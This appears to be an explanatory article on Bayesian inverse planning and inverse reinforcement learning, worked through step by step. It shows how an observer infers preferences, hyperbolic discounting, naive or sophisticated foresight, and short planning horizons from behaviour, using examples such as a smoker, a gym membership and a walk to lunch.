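# Inferring hyperbolic discounting and short planning horizons from behaviour by Bayesian inverse planning

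## Inferring preferences by inverting a model of planning

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. An observer starts with a model of how agents plan, which predicts behaviour from a set of preferences. The observer then inverts the model using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to infer how probable different preferences are given the observed behaviour.

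People often give in to temptations they meant to resist, and they look only a little way ahead, but most work of this kind assumes that the agent plans well apart from random slips. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the model of planning and inferred them together with the agent's preferences. Hyperbolic discounting is a way of weighting delayed rewards that makes people change their minds as a reward draws near. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016–2019), by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, adds agents that plan only a few steps ahead.

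### A walk to lunch as a decision problem

In the book's running example, Bob leaves work and wants to eat somewhere he likes without walking too far. He knows the streets, and he can walk to a vegetarian salad bar, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut chain.

To reason about Bob formally, the observer uses a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has four parts. A *state* describes everything relevant to what can happen next, which here is mainly Bob's position on a grid of streets. An *action* is something he can do in a state, such as moving one square up, down, left or right. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of landing in each possible next state after an action. A *reward* is a number for how good an action's immediate outcome is for the agent. Many researchers, including Evans and colleagues, call this "utility" instead. "Markov" refers to the assumption that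 the chances for the next state depend on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

In one version of the problem, the salad bar is worth 3 to Bob, the noodle shop 2 and each donut branch 1, and each step he walks subtracts 0.1. The salad bar is seven steps away, so going there gives him a total of 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. The noodle shop, five steps away, gives him 1.5, the nearer donut branch 0.6 and the farther one 0.5. If Bob maximises this total, he goes to the salad bar.

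He has to choose one step at a time, though, and a single step along a street has no merit of its own. Its merit lies in where it leads. The *value* of an action, written Q(s, a), therefore adds the reward the agent gets at once to the value of what it expects to do afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward function, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E is the average over the possibilities. The agent calculates value backwards from the restaurant to the first step. The formula also includes the agent's forecast of its own later choices, and that forecast may be wrong.

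Planning produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Unlike an everyday plan, a policy also covers states the agent is trying to avoid. The book gives the example of Alice, who is hiking on a wet day and slips sideways with probability 0.1 at every step. She sets out on a long path to keep away from a steep hill, but her policy also specifies what she would do if she slipped onto the short path at the outset.

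### Softmax choice

If Bob always took the best action, one inefficient step would refute every reward function on which that step was inefficient. Real behaviour is too untidy for that, so observers usually assume *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann choice. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b))

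The denominator sums over all available actions b so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach perfect maximisation.

Under this rule, the probability of choosing the better of two options is 1 / (1 + exp(−α × D)), where D is the difference between their values. The table applies this formula to two of Bob's choices, treating each as a single decision between two destinations.

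| α | Salad bar rather than noodle shop (2.3 against 1.5) | Nearer rather than farther donut branch (0.6 against 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.73 |

At α = 5, Bob rarely gets the important choice wrong, yet he picks the worse donut branch nearly four times in ten. A softmax agent makes most of its mistakes when they lose little utility. The book compares it to a person who dawdles when little is at stake but concentrates when a lot is.

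The choice probabilities depend only on the product of α and the difference. If an observer doubles all the rewards and halves α, every probability stays the same, so the observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent has strong preferences and acts on them carelessly or has weak preferences and acts on them carefully.

Softmax noise is randomness in the agent's choices, unlike the slipperiness of Alice's path, which is part of the environment and which a sensible planner takes into account. The softmax rule is popular because it is mathematically convenient and psychologists have tested it on human choices. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also cites several studies in which it worked well for learning from human demonstrations and for predicting what people would do next.

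### Running the model backwards

Suppose now that the observer knows the streets but not Bob's tastes. Write D for the data, meaning the list of states in which the observer saw Bob and the action he took in each. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

On the right, P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to reward function R before seeing Bob act. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with reward function R would have acted as Bob did. The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of R after the observer has seen Bob's actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing each product by the sum of the products over all candidate reward functions gives probabilities. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the likelihood under softmax choice as the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed actions, with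 one factor for each state-action pair in the data.

In a simple example, the observer considers two equally likely hypotheses about Bob's rewards. Under the first, the rewards are those above. Under the second, the salad bar and the noodle shop swap rewards, so noodles are worth 3 and salad 2, or 2.5 and 1.3 after subtracting the cost of walking. The observer assumes α = 1 and sees Bob go to the salad bar. A salad-lover does this with probability 0.69 and a noodle-lover with probability 0.23, so the posterior probability that Bob prefers salad is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.23), or about 0.75. A second salad the next day raises it to 0.90. If the observer had assumed that Bob chooses the better option more reliably, with α = 5, a single visit would have raised it above 0.99.

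Real problems have far too many possible reward functions for this kind of arithmetic. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the earliest Bayesian formulation to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. The method that goes back to their work uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw a large sample of reward functions from the posterior. This is a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Researchers are still looking for better approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. Evans and colleagues could avoid the difficulty because their problems were small enough for them to enumerate every combination on a coarse grid of values.

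Bayesian inference gives the observer a distribution over reward functions, not a single best guess. This matters because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

### Three fields with one problem

The method developed in three fields under three names. In artificial intelligence it is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a name that Evans and colleagues credit to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. Much of the field's interest in IRL is practical, because a program that has recovered a demonstrator's reward function can then find its own policy that performs well under that function.

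Cognitive scientists call this inference *Bayesian inverse planning*. They study it as part of human psychology, because people constantly infer one another's aims from their movements, and a model that does the same can be tested against human judgements. Economists use *structural estimation*, which fits the parameters of an explicit model of decision-making to recorded choices. In their conference slides, Evans and colleagues describe it as the economic counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They say it could be used to learn, for example, how people value work against leisure, or the short term against the long term.

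All three try to infer the reward function rather than just summarise the behaviour. The reason given in the slides is that preferences endure, while the policy they produce depends on circumstances. If the salad bar closes, an observer can still predict where Bob will go from how he ranks the other restaurants, but not from a record of his usual route.

### The smoker who wants to quit

The argument against treating human error as noise rests on an example. In the book's version, Fred smokes every day, though he has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows how smoking affects his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

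An observer who sees only whether Fred smokes might model each day as one softmax choice between smoking and abstaining, with the same values every day. If abstaining has the higher value for Fred, the probability that he smokes on a given day is below one half for any α, and the probability that he smokes thirty days in a row is below 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. Assuming more noise only moves the daily probability closer to one half, so it does not lead the observer to the right answer, that Fred prefers to abstain. A reward function on which smoking is much the better option makes the thirty days nearly certain. Unless the prior overwhelmingly favours a preference for abstaining, the observer concludes that Fred prefers smoking and predicts that he will smoke on day thirty-one.

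The prediction is correct, but the conclusion about what Fred values is wrong. Evans and colleagues warn that good predictions do not show that a model has identified a person's preferences. Softmax models can therefore have a respectable record of forecasting human actions and still mislead here. Their forecasts hold up while circumstances stay the same, but an observer who believes that Fred prefers smoking has no reason to expect him to buy nicotine patches or throw his cigarettes away when he gets the chance.

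Fred's error is *systematic*. He errs in the same direction every time, and anyone who knows him can predict it. The book gives other examples, such as a student who always means to start an assignment early but always finishes it just before the deadline. Someone who makes large errors in one part of life also does not necessarily make them in others, and Fred may be punctual and good with money. The noise model cannot represent this because a single α governs all his choices. An observer who lowers α to explain the smoking must also expect Fred to make large errors everywhere else.

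According to the book, the assumption that Fred plans well can't be saved by supposing that each craving briefly convinces him smoking is worth it. A rational agent changes its beliefs only when it receives evidence, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him evidence about the world. It is harder to rule out the economic view that addicts weigh the later costs correctly and smoke anyway. That view is fully consistent with Fred's daily smoking, but his regret and failed attempts to stop count against it. An observer can use this evidence only with a model in which a person may act against his own considered preference.

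### Why AI researchers want to know

Evans and colleagues open their paper by claiming that learning what people value is an important use of machine learning. Their first examples are learning which posts or photos a website should show someone, or which jobs and activities that person would find rewarding. A recommender system that uses the noise model to infer Fred's preferences from his purchases will offer him more cigarettes.

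The researchers also hope to help AI systems learn human preferences. People will delegate long and complicated decisions to these systems only if the systems reliably act in accordance with their preferences, and preferences in complex matters are hard to write down. Asking people has limits too, because we act on preferences that we can't report in numbers. The slides give driving and the detailed planning of a holiday as examples. That leaves learning from behaviour, using a model that allows for human failings. The researchers called the paper a first step and did not present their method as ready for such uses.

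An observer who inverts a model of planning has three main unknowns to infer. The *rewards* represent what the agent wants. The *discounting* is how quickly a reward loses weight with delay. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. IRL has mostly assumed exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this restriction a serious limitation, given the evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

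Preferences, discounting and a short planning horizon can each explain the same choice. Suppose Bob is next to a donut shop and three steps from a salad bar, and he goes in for a donut. He may like donuts best. He may prefer salad but give little weight to anything three steps away, or he may plan only two steps ahead and so not consider the salad bar. The 2016 paper infers the agent's rewards, discounting, beliefs and noise, but has no parameter for the planning horizon. The book adds one.

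## Hyperbolic discounting and what an agent expects of its later selves

A taste for donuts is the easiest explanation of Bob's donut to model, since it only changes the reward function. Discounting is harder to model because the observer has to specify its shape and what the agent believes about its own later choices. Two agents with the same rewards and discounting can act differently if they have different beliefs about their later choices.

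### Three discount functions

A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight an agent now puts on a reward t steps away. An immediate reward has full weight, so d(0) = 1. To evaluate a plan, the agent multiplies each reward by the weight for its delay and adds up the results.

*Exponential discounting* weights a reward t steps away by d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. *Hyperbolic discounting* uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* puts weight 1 on the present and β × δ^t on every later step. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, while a β below 1 lowers the weight of everything that isn't immediate, an effect economists call *present bias*. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, trace this form to Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of altruism between generations, which Laibson later applied to a single person.

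The table compares the three. The number in brackets is the fraction of the weight that survives one further step of delay.

| Steps away | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0.90) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.45) |
| 1 | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.50 (0.67) | 0.45 (0.90) |
| 2 | 0.81 (0.90) | 0.33 (0.75) | 0.41 (0.90) |
| 10 | 0.35 (0.90) | 0.09 (0.92) | 0.17 (0.90) |
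| 30 | 0.04 (0.90) | 0.03 (0.97) | 0.02 (0.90) |

Each extra step of delay reduces the exponential discounter's weight on a reward by a tenth. The hyperbolic discounter's weight falls by half at the first step but by only about 3 per cent from step 30 to step 31. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts the sharp early drop into a single step and is exponential after that, which makes it easier to calculate with.

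Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. If each step is a day and k = 1, an agent offered the $100 now compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, it compares 100/31, about 3.23, with 110/32, about 3.44, and prefers to wait for the $110. When the first payment is nine days away, the two values are equal, at 100/10 and 110/11, and after that the agent prefers the $100, even though it has learned nothing new.

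An exponential discounter never does this. It compares 100 with 110γ when the money is close, and the same two numbers multiplied by γ^30 when the money is a month away. Whether γ makes it patient or impatient, it makes the same choice both times.

When delays are measured in days, k = 1 discounts real money far too steeply, since it cuts a payment a month away to 1/31 of its value. Any k above 0.1 produces the reversal, but even k = 0.11 leaves that payment with less than a quarter of its value. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 shows the same reversal without discounting the distant future so steeply.

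### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

*Time inconsistency* means ranking the same future options differently as time passes, with no new information. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will continue to confirm it. He found that only an exponential discount function guarantees this.

A choice between two rewards shows why. Suppose the agent can have x on one date or a larger reward y one step later. At t steps before the first date, it prefers the later reward if d(t + 1) × y exceeds d(t) × x, that is, if d(t + 1)/d(t) exceeds x/y. The table gives d(t + 1)/d(t) in brackets. If this fraction differs between two distances, some pair of rewards has a ratio x/y between the two values, and the agent will change its mind about that pair as it moves from one distance to the other. To never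 change its mind about any such pair, an agent must have the same fraction at every distance, so its weights must be γ^t. Conversely, when an exponential discounter moves forward by n steps, it divides all the remaining weights by γ^n, which can't change the order of any two plans.

Strotz's proof concerns a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. Under the best plan, the benefit of one more unit, multiplied by the discount weight for its date, is equal at all dates. When the consumer plans again later, the weights have shifted, and the old plan is still best only if the weight falls with delay at a constant proportional rate.

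The theorem assumes that the weight given to a reward depends on how far away it is, not on the date. Strotz does let people value a reward more on certain dates, such as champagne on a birthday, but he treats this as part of the reward, and it doesn't change as the date approaches. Wiegand (2026) stresses the importance of this assumption in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, a dissertation whose chapter on discounting was co-written with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. If patience may change with the date, an agent is also consistent whenever the weight it gives on date τ to a reward on date t has the form f(t)/f(τ). One such function looks much like a hyperbola on day zero, but the agent then becomes more patient at exactly the rate needed to keep its old plans. A hyperbolic curve measured on a single day therefore doesn't prove inconsistency.

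### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An inconsistent agent has no single best policy, because the policy that looks best at the start may not look best later. An observer therefore can't predict the agent's behaviour from its discount function alone. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways the agent might act.

A *naive* agent works out the best plan from its current state and takes the first action. At the next state it plans again, with discount weights recalculated from there. It always assumes it will carry out the rest of the plan, and it can be wrong every time. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift.

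The *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. This is Strotz's "consistent planning", in which a person looks for the best plan among those he will actually follow.

A *resolute* agent makes the plan that is best at the start and sticks to it, whatever it would prefer later. Strotz would not have counted this as rational. He argued that if a plan is no longer the best, the fact that it once was is no reason to follow it. In his account, people who want to hold themselves to today's plan have to *precommit*, by removing options or attaching penalties to them. He had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

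Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of agent act optimally in the ordinary sense under exponential discounting. Under other forms of discounting, the three can behave differently. A resolute agent may have to keep track of time, because its original plan can call for different actions in the same state at different times. A sophisticated agent's later self may be indifferent between two actions when its present self strongly prefers one, so several sophisticated policies with different values can exist for one problem. Skalse and Abate resolve this by assuming that the agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability.

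Evans and colleagues build naive and sophisticated agents by adding a variable to the value formula. This is the delay d, the number of steps ahead at which the agent is imagining itself (a number here, and not the function d(t)):

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

P_d(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q_d(s, a))

The first line is the value the agent now assigns to taking action a in state s, if it gets there d steps from now. The second applies the softmax rule to these values. When the agent really chooses, the delay is 0, so its behaviour follows P_0.

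The naive and sophisticated agents differ in how they draw the imagined next action a′. The naive agent draws it from P_{d+1}, as if its later self would weigh rewards from today's point of view, while the sophisticated agent draws it from P_0, the rule it will use when it gets there. Both value the consequences at delay d + 1, from today's point of view, so a sophisticated agent can foresee a choice and disapprove of it.

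This model has no resolute agent. The observer infers whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. The two papers also treat noise slightly differently. Evans and colleagues' agents expect their later choices to be noisy, while Skalse and Abate's agents choose noisily now but plan as if every later choice will be exact. This difference disappears when α is large.

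### The gym problem

Skalse and Abate illustrate the three agents with a three-state problem. At the start, the agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). If it buys the membership, it reaches a second state, where it can exercise (reward −16) or go home (reward 0). Exercising leads to a third state, where it enjoys the benefits (reward 30). The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

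From the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

Going home at once is worth 0, and buying and then going home is worth −1. The full plan is the best of the three. Once the agent has bought the membership, though, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is worth 0.

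In the recursion, the naive agent evaluates the second choice at delay 1, where exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 and not exercising is worth 0. It therefore expects to exercise and buys the membership. When it arrives, the delay is 0 and it goes home. The sophisticated agent evaluates the second choice at delay 0, sees that it will go home, and concludes that if it bought the membership it would only lose the fee.

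| Agent | What it expects to do after buying | What it does | Total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exercise | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Go home | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | Exercise | Buys, exercises, enjoys | 13 |

Foresight lets the sophisticated agent avoid the fee, but the agent still doesn't exercise. At the start it would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced it to follow the plan, which is the demand for precommitment that Strotz described.

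An observer can learn more from the naive agent's behaviour. An agent that plans correctly and expects to skip the gym would not buy a membership, so buying one and then going home suggests either a mistaken forecast or a slip. An agent that goes home without buying one might be sophisticated, or might hate exercise. Evans and colleagues use the same contrast in a city, where a naive agent walking to a cafe gives in to a donut shop on the way and a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid it.

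### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting leads to the same kind of abandoned plan. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* models such agents as choosing paths through a graph of tasks. In one example, a naive student with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has three weeks to finish two projects. Her effort for a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one, and 9 if she does both. The reward for passing the course is 16.

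In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like an effort of 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both to the end feels like 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, the two projects take an effort of 9, but the reward, which the model always treats as still to come, feels like 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does one project then and the other in the last week, and passes. Removing an option helps her, which can't happen to an agent that plans consistently.

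Making the naive student sophisticated would not always help. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024), a set of lecture slides on work by O'Donoghue and Rabin, contrasts tasks that have immediate costs with tasks that have immediate rewards. Both examples use β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

The first task is to write a term paper, which costs 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on which of four periods the student does it in. The later reward is the same each time. A time-consistent student writes it at once. The naive student always finds today's cost larger than half of tomorrow's (3 against 2.5, then 5 against 4, then 8 against 6.5) and so delays until the last period, when the cost is 13. A sophisticated student also puts it off at first, because 2.5 is less than 3. In the second period, she knows that she would put it off again in the third, so waiting would mean a cost of 13, which she discounts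 to 6.5. That is more than the current cost of 5, so she writes the paper.

Now suppose she can go to the cinema on one of four weekends, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person waits for the last one. The naive person waits until the third weekend, then goes because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that she would go on the third weekend, so on the second she would compare 5 with half of 8 and go. Foreseeing that too, she compares 3 with half of 5 on the first weekend and goes then, to the worst of the four films.

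O'Donoghue and Rabin's general results, as Sarver gives them, follow the same pattern. If costs are immediate, a very slight present bias does little harm to a sophisticated agent but can harm a naive agent as much as the limits on costs and rewards allow. If rewards are immediate, the sophisticated agent can be harmed that much, and the naive agent is harmed little.

People may also fall between the two types. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of *partial naivete*, the person knows that she will be present-biased but thinks her future β will be between its true value and 1. A small change in this belief can change her behaviour abruptly. In the term-paper example, a student who expects a β of 5/8 or more delays to the end, like a fully naive one. If she expects a β between 8/13 and 5/8, a range of about 0.01, she writes the paper immediately, because she thinks that waiting now would mean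 waiting two periods. If she expects a β below 8/13, she behaves like the sophisticated student. So an observer can't assume that someone who delays longer knows herself less well. Evans and colleagues model only the two extremes.

### Do people discount this way?

Skalse and Abate cite evidence for hyperbolic discounting in people and other animals, going back to 1981. People in experiments reverse their choices as the $100 example predicts. O'Donoghue and Rabin caution that the evidence is stronger for the general pattern, in which the earlier of two rewards becomes more attractive as it gets closer, than for the exact hyperbolic curve.

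To observe inconsistency directly, an experimenter must ask people about the same two payments on two different days. It is much easier to ask two questions in one sitting, one about now and tomorrow and one about 30 and 31 days from now. Wiegand uses three terms from the economist Halevy to distinguish these tests. Choices are *stationary* if, on a given day, delaying both payments equally doesn't change them. They are *consistent* if people choose the same way between the same two dated payments whenever the experimenter asks. They are *time-invariant* if people give the same answer to the same question, with the same delays, on different days. Any two of these imply the third. Standard hyperbolic discounting satisfies only time invariance, so a reversal found in one sitting is evidence of inconsistency only if the person's discounting doesn't change from week to week.

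Wiegand and his co-authors tested this by surveying economics students at the University of Oregon every two weeks for twelve weeks. The students chose between tickets for an earlier and a later drawing for $300. The later drawing always gave them 242 tickets out of 100,000, and the earlier one between 202 and 244.

When fitted in the usual way, with discounting held fixed, the choices showed mild present bias. The estimated β was about 0.97, with an ordinary discount rate of roughly 10 per cent a year, and 89 per cent of the students who completed every survey had an estimated β below 1. Someone with β = 0.97 would value $110 tomorrow at about $107, and so would wait rather than take $100 today. The reversal would appear only if the reward for waiting a day were below about 3 per cent.

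The students also became less patient over the weeks. At first they gave up about 3 per cent of their tickets to avoid a two-week wait, and by the end about 6 per cent. Within the same survey, it made no significant difference whether the earlier drawing was immediate. But choices about the same drawings differed clearly between those made two weeks ahead and those made on the day. The drift in patience explained 72 per cent of the inconsistency. Of the students who completed every survey, 59 per cent became less patient and 32 per cent became more patient.

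The experiment is small. Of the 153 students who began, 79 completed every survey, and the chance of winning with 242 tickets was worth only about 73 cents. Wiegand thinks the drift comes from this particular group and period, or from making the same choices repeatedly, rather than from a long-run trend. Still, earlier two-date experiments also found that preferences change over time. In Halevy's, between 32 and 56 per cent of participants had preferences that changed in ways the usual models can't represent.

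In inverse planning, the observer usually assumes that the agent's discount parameter k stays constant. But an agent that discounts exponentially and grows less patient over time will abandon its plans much as a hyperbolic discounter does, and an observer who holds k fixed will mistake the change for hyperbolic discounting.

Drift has several possible explanations. Wiegand lists people learning what they like, thinking a choice over, cooling off, and having their finances change. Some of it may be carelessness, since the share of comparisons that count as time-invariant rises from 44 to 70 per cent when he ignores differences of six tickets or fewer. Distrust can also look like impatience, because a person who doubts that a later payment will arrive has good reason to take the earlier one. The researchers recruited at their own university partly because students there would trust them to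 pay.

In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) offer a different kind of rival explanation, in which time inconsistency comes from foresight rather than a weakness for the immediate. They argue that someone who looks ahead properly cares about his overall well-being on future days, not just the pleasure of each day, and that such a person must be time-inconsistent.

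For example, suppose an agent's well-being today is today's reward plus a share of its well-being on every later day, where the share for a day t days away is 0.45^t. Tomorrow's reward then has weight 0.45. The reward on the day after counts once directly, with weight 0.45² = 0.2025, and again through tomorrow's well-being, with weight 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, for a total of 0.405. Repeating this for later days gives exactly the quasi-hyperbolic weights in the table, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The agent behaves like a present-biased one, but its β comes from caring about its future well-being.

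### Which self's ranking counts?

Suppose an observer has worked out both the rewards and the discounting of the agent in the gym problem, and the agent has bought the membership but is about to go home. Whether the agent prefers to exercise depends on whether the rewards are discounted. Exercising is better by 14 without discounting, but worse by 1 under the weights the agent uses at that moment.

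Evans and colleagues judge what an agent prefers by undiscounted reward, so the walker who gives in to the donut shop still prefers the cafe if it gives her more total reward. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* likewise judges an agent's path by its real costs, not the costs the agent perceives along the way.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion is close to this. They judge an outcome by its *long-run utility*, which is how the person would rank it before the first decision, when nothing is immediate and β discounts everything equally. In Sarver's examples, where δ = 1, this is reward minus cost. If δ is below 1, the two criteria differ, because O'Donoghue and Rabin treat only β as an error and keep the ordinary impatience in δ. For example, given a choice between a reward of 10 now and 11 in fifty years, waiting gives the higher undiscounted reward. With δ = 0.97 a year, the later reward has a long-run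 utility of only about 2.4, and few people would call it a mistake to take the 10. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't allow this division, since a single parameter, k, produces both the reversals and the ordinary impatience.

A good reason for using undiscounted reward is that the agent once ranked its options that way. Hyperbolic weights become more equal as rewards get further away, so an agent that compares plans of limited length far enough in advance ranks them by their undiscounted totals. In the $100 example, ten days in advance is enough. For the choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 11 fifty years later, with k = 1 and each step a year, the agent would have to compare them about 500 years in advance. The argument is therefore strong for choices about gyms and donuts but weak for decisions that span a lifetime.

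Strotz had some sympathy with the distant view. He thought people could be trusted to divide their resources between future dates if none of those dates was close, and he would have let them make binding commitments if these took effect a couple of years later.

But he also gave the best argument on the other side. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share the income of an estate. Each brother has his own favourites. The eldest controls the money, and every year he dies and the next takes over. There is no obvious reason why the first brother's wishes should bind the rest. The earlier self in the gym problem is not impartial either. It gives the effort of exercising half weight because a later self will be making it.

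If Galperti and Strulovici are right, the momentary ranking reflects a reasonable concern for the future rather than weakness, and someone who corrects for β overrules that concern. Wiegand's results also raise a practical worry that when people abandon plans because their patience has changed, holding them to the old plan may leave them worse off.

Some outcomes can be judged worse without choosing between the agent's selves. Sarver points out that procrastination can lead to outcomes that every self ranks below doing the task at once. The naive agent's wasted fee is similar, since the first self would rather have kept the money and the second gets nothing from it. But the two selves disagree about whether the agent should have exercised, and Strotz thought such questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

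An observer can infer the rewards and k without settling the question, because the same rewards and k produce both rankings. But the answer matters when someone acts on the result. Someone helping Fred, the smoker who wants to quit, would offer him nicotine patches if they went by his undiscounted rewards, but a cigarette if they went by his ranking during a craving.

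## Planning only a few steps ahead, and how it differs from discounting

Bob may also miss out on the salad bar because it lies beyond the point where he stops planning. Skalse and Abate treat such a limit as one more discount function, which they call *bounded planning*:

d(t) = 1 if t ≤ n, and d(t) = 0 if t > n

An agent with planning horizon n gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to later ones. With n = 0, it considers only the immediate reward. Some researchers count the present as the first step, so their horizon is n + 1.

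The agent applies this function again at every step, so its window moves forward with it. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes such an agent in a 1,000-step problem. Its first action is the best one for rewards up to step 5, its second for rewards up to step 6, and so on. It never plans for the whole problem, which usually saves a lot of computation.

Because the window moves, the agent is time-inconsistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that a sliding horizon has this effect, but that an agent that cares about rewards only up to a fixed date, such as its retirement, is time-consistent. The fixed-date agent doesn't contradict Strotz's theorem, because the weight it gives a reward depends on the reward's date.

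An exponential discounter also has something like a sliding horizon, since it gives very distant rewards almost no weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls this an *effective horizon* and points out that it doesn't make the agent inconsistent. It can still make the agent perform badly, because any horizon is too short for some task.

### What a myopic agent leaves out

The book describes two kinds of myopic agent. A *reward-myopic* agent ignores rewards beyond its horizon, as in the definition above. An *update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes it will stop learning from what it observes after a certain number of steps. Because it actually keeps learning, its model of its later self is wrong, as a naive hyperbolic discounter's is.

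Planning only a few steps ahead and discounting lead to different behaviour when an agent has to explore. In one of the book's problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and an unknown option. It thinks the unknown option has a 0.3 chance of always giving champagne, worth 20, and a 0.7 chance of always giving nothing. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 and the agent has ten choices. Taking chocolate every time earns 100. Trying the unknown option once and then keeping to whichever is better earns 200 with probability 0.3 and 90 with probability 0.7, which averages 123.

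An update-myopic agent that expects to learn only from its next choice still finds this plan, because one try reveals everything. A reward-myopic agent with n = 0 compares an average of 6 with 10 and takes the chocolate. With n = 1 it compares 19 with 20 over two choices and takes the chocolate again. It tries the unknown option only with n = 2 or more. Random errors can partly make up for a short horizon. In the book's simulation of a similar problem with two uncertain options, an agent with n = 0 and α = 10 came close to the best possible average over 100 choices, because its noise made it try both.

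Update-myopic agents fail when they must first travel to the place where they can learn something. In the book's restaurant search problem, a visitor knows that restaurant A has quality 3, and that one of two neighbouring restaurants, D and E, has quality 5 and the other 0. She can find out which is which only by walking up to them. If she expects to learn this on arrival, she values the trip at 5 minus a little for the walk. If she assumes she will have stopped learning by then, she values either restaurant at 2.5, the average, and so prefers A. The book cites evidence that myopic updating accurately describes how people play simple gambling games.

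Other agents search only a few steps ahead but don't treat the rest as worthless. Many chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position they reach. Such an agent values a plan by

R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ + V̂(sₙ₊₁),

where V̂ is a rough estimate of everything that follows from the state after the last step of the search. The reward-myopic agent is the special case in which V̂ is always zero. At the other extreme, an agent with a perfect V̂ needs to look only one step ahead to act as well as possible. Farsighted behaviour is therefore no proof of a deep search.

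As a related remedy, the book suggests giving reward-myopic agents artificial short-term rewards that stand in for long-term value. In its example, a mountain gets more exhausting to climb all the way to the summit, so an agent with a short horizon would turn back unless it were rewarded for gaining height. An observer who didn't know about this reward might conclude that the agent enjoys climbing. To separate goals from limits on planning, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers an agent's goals together with how much computation it does.

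### The gym problem with a short horizon

In the gym problem, the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. Suppose a reward-myopic agent faces this problem, replanning at each step and not discounting within its horizon.

| Horizon n | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, once a member | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
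| 0 | −1 | −16 | Goes home at once |
| 1 | −1 | 14 | Goes home at once |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | Buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits |

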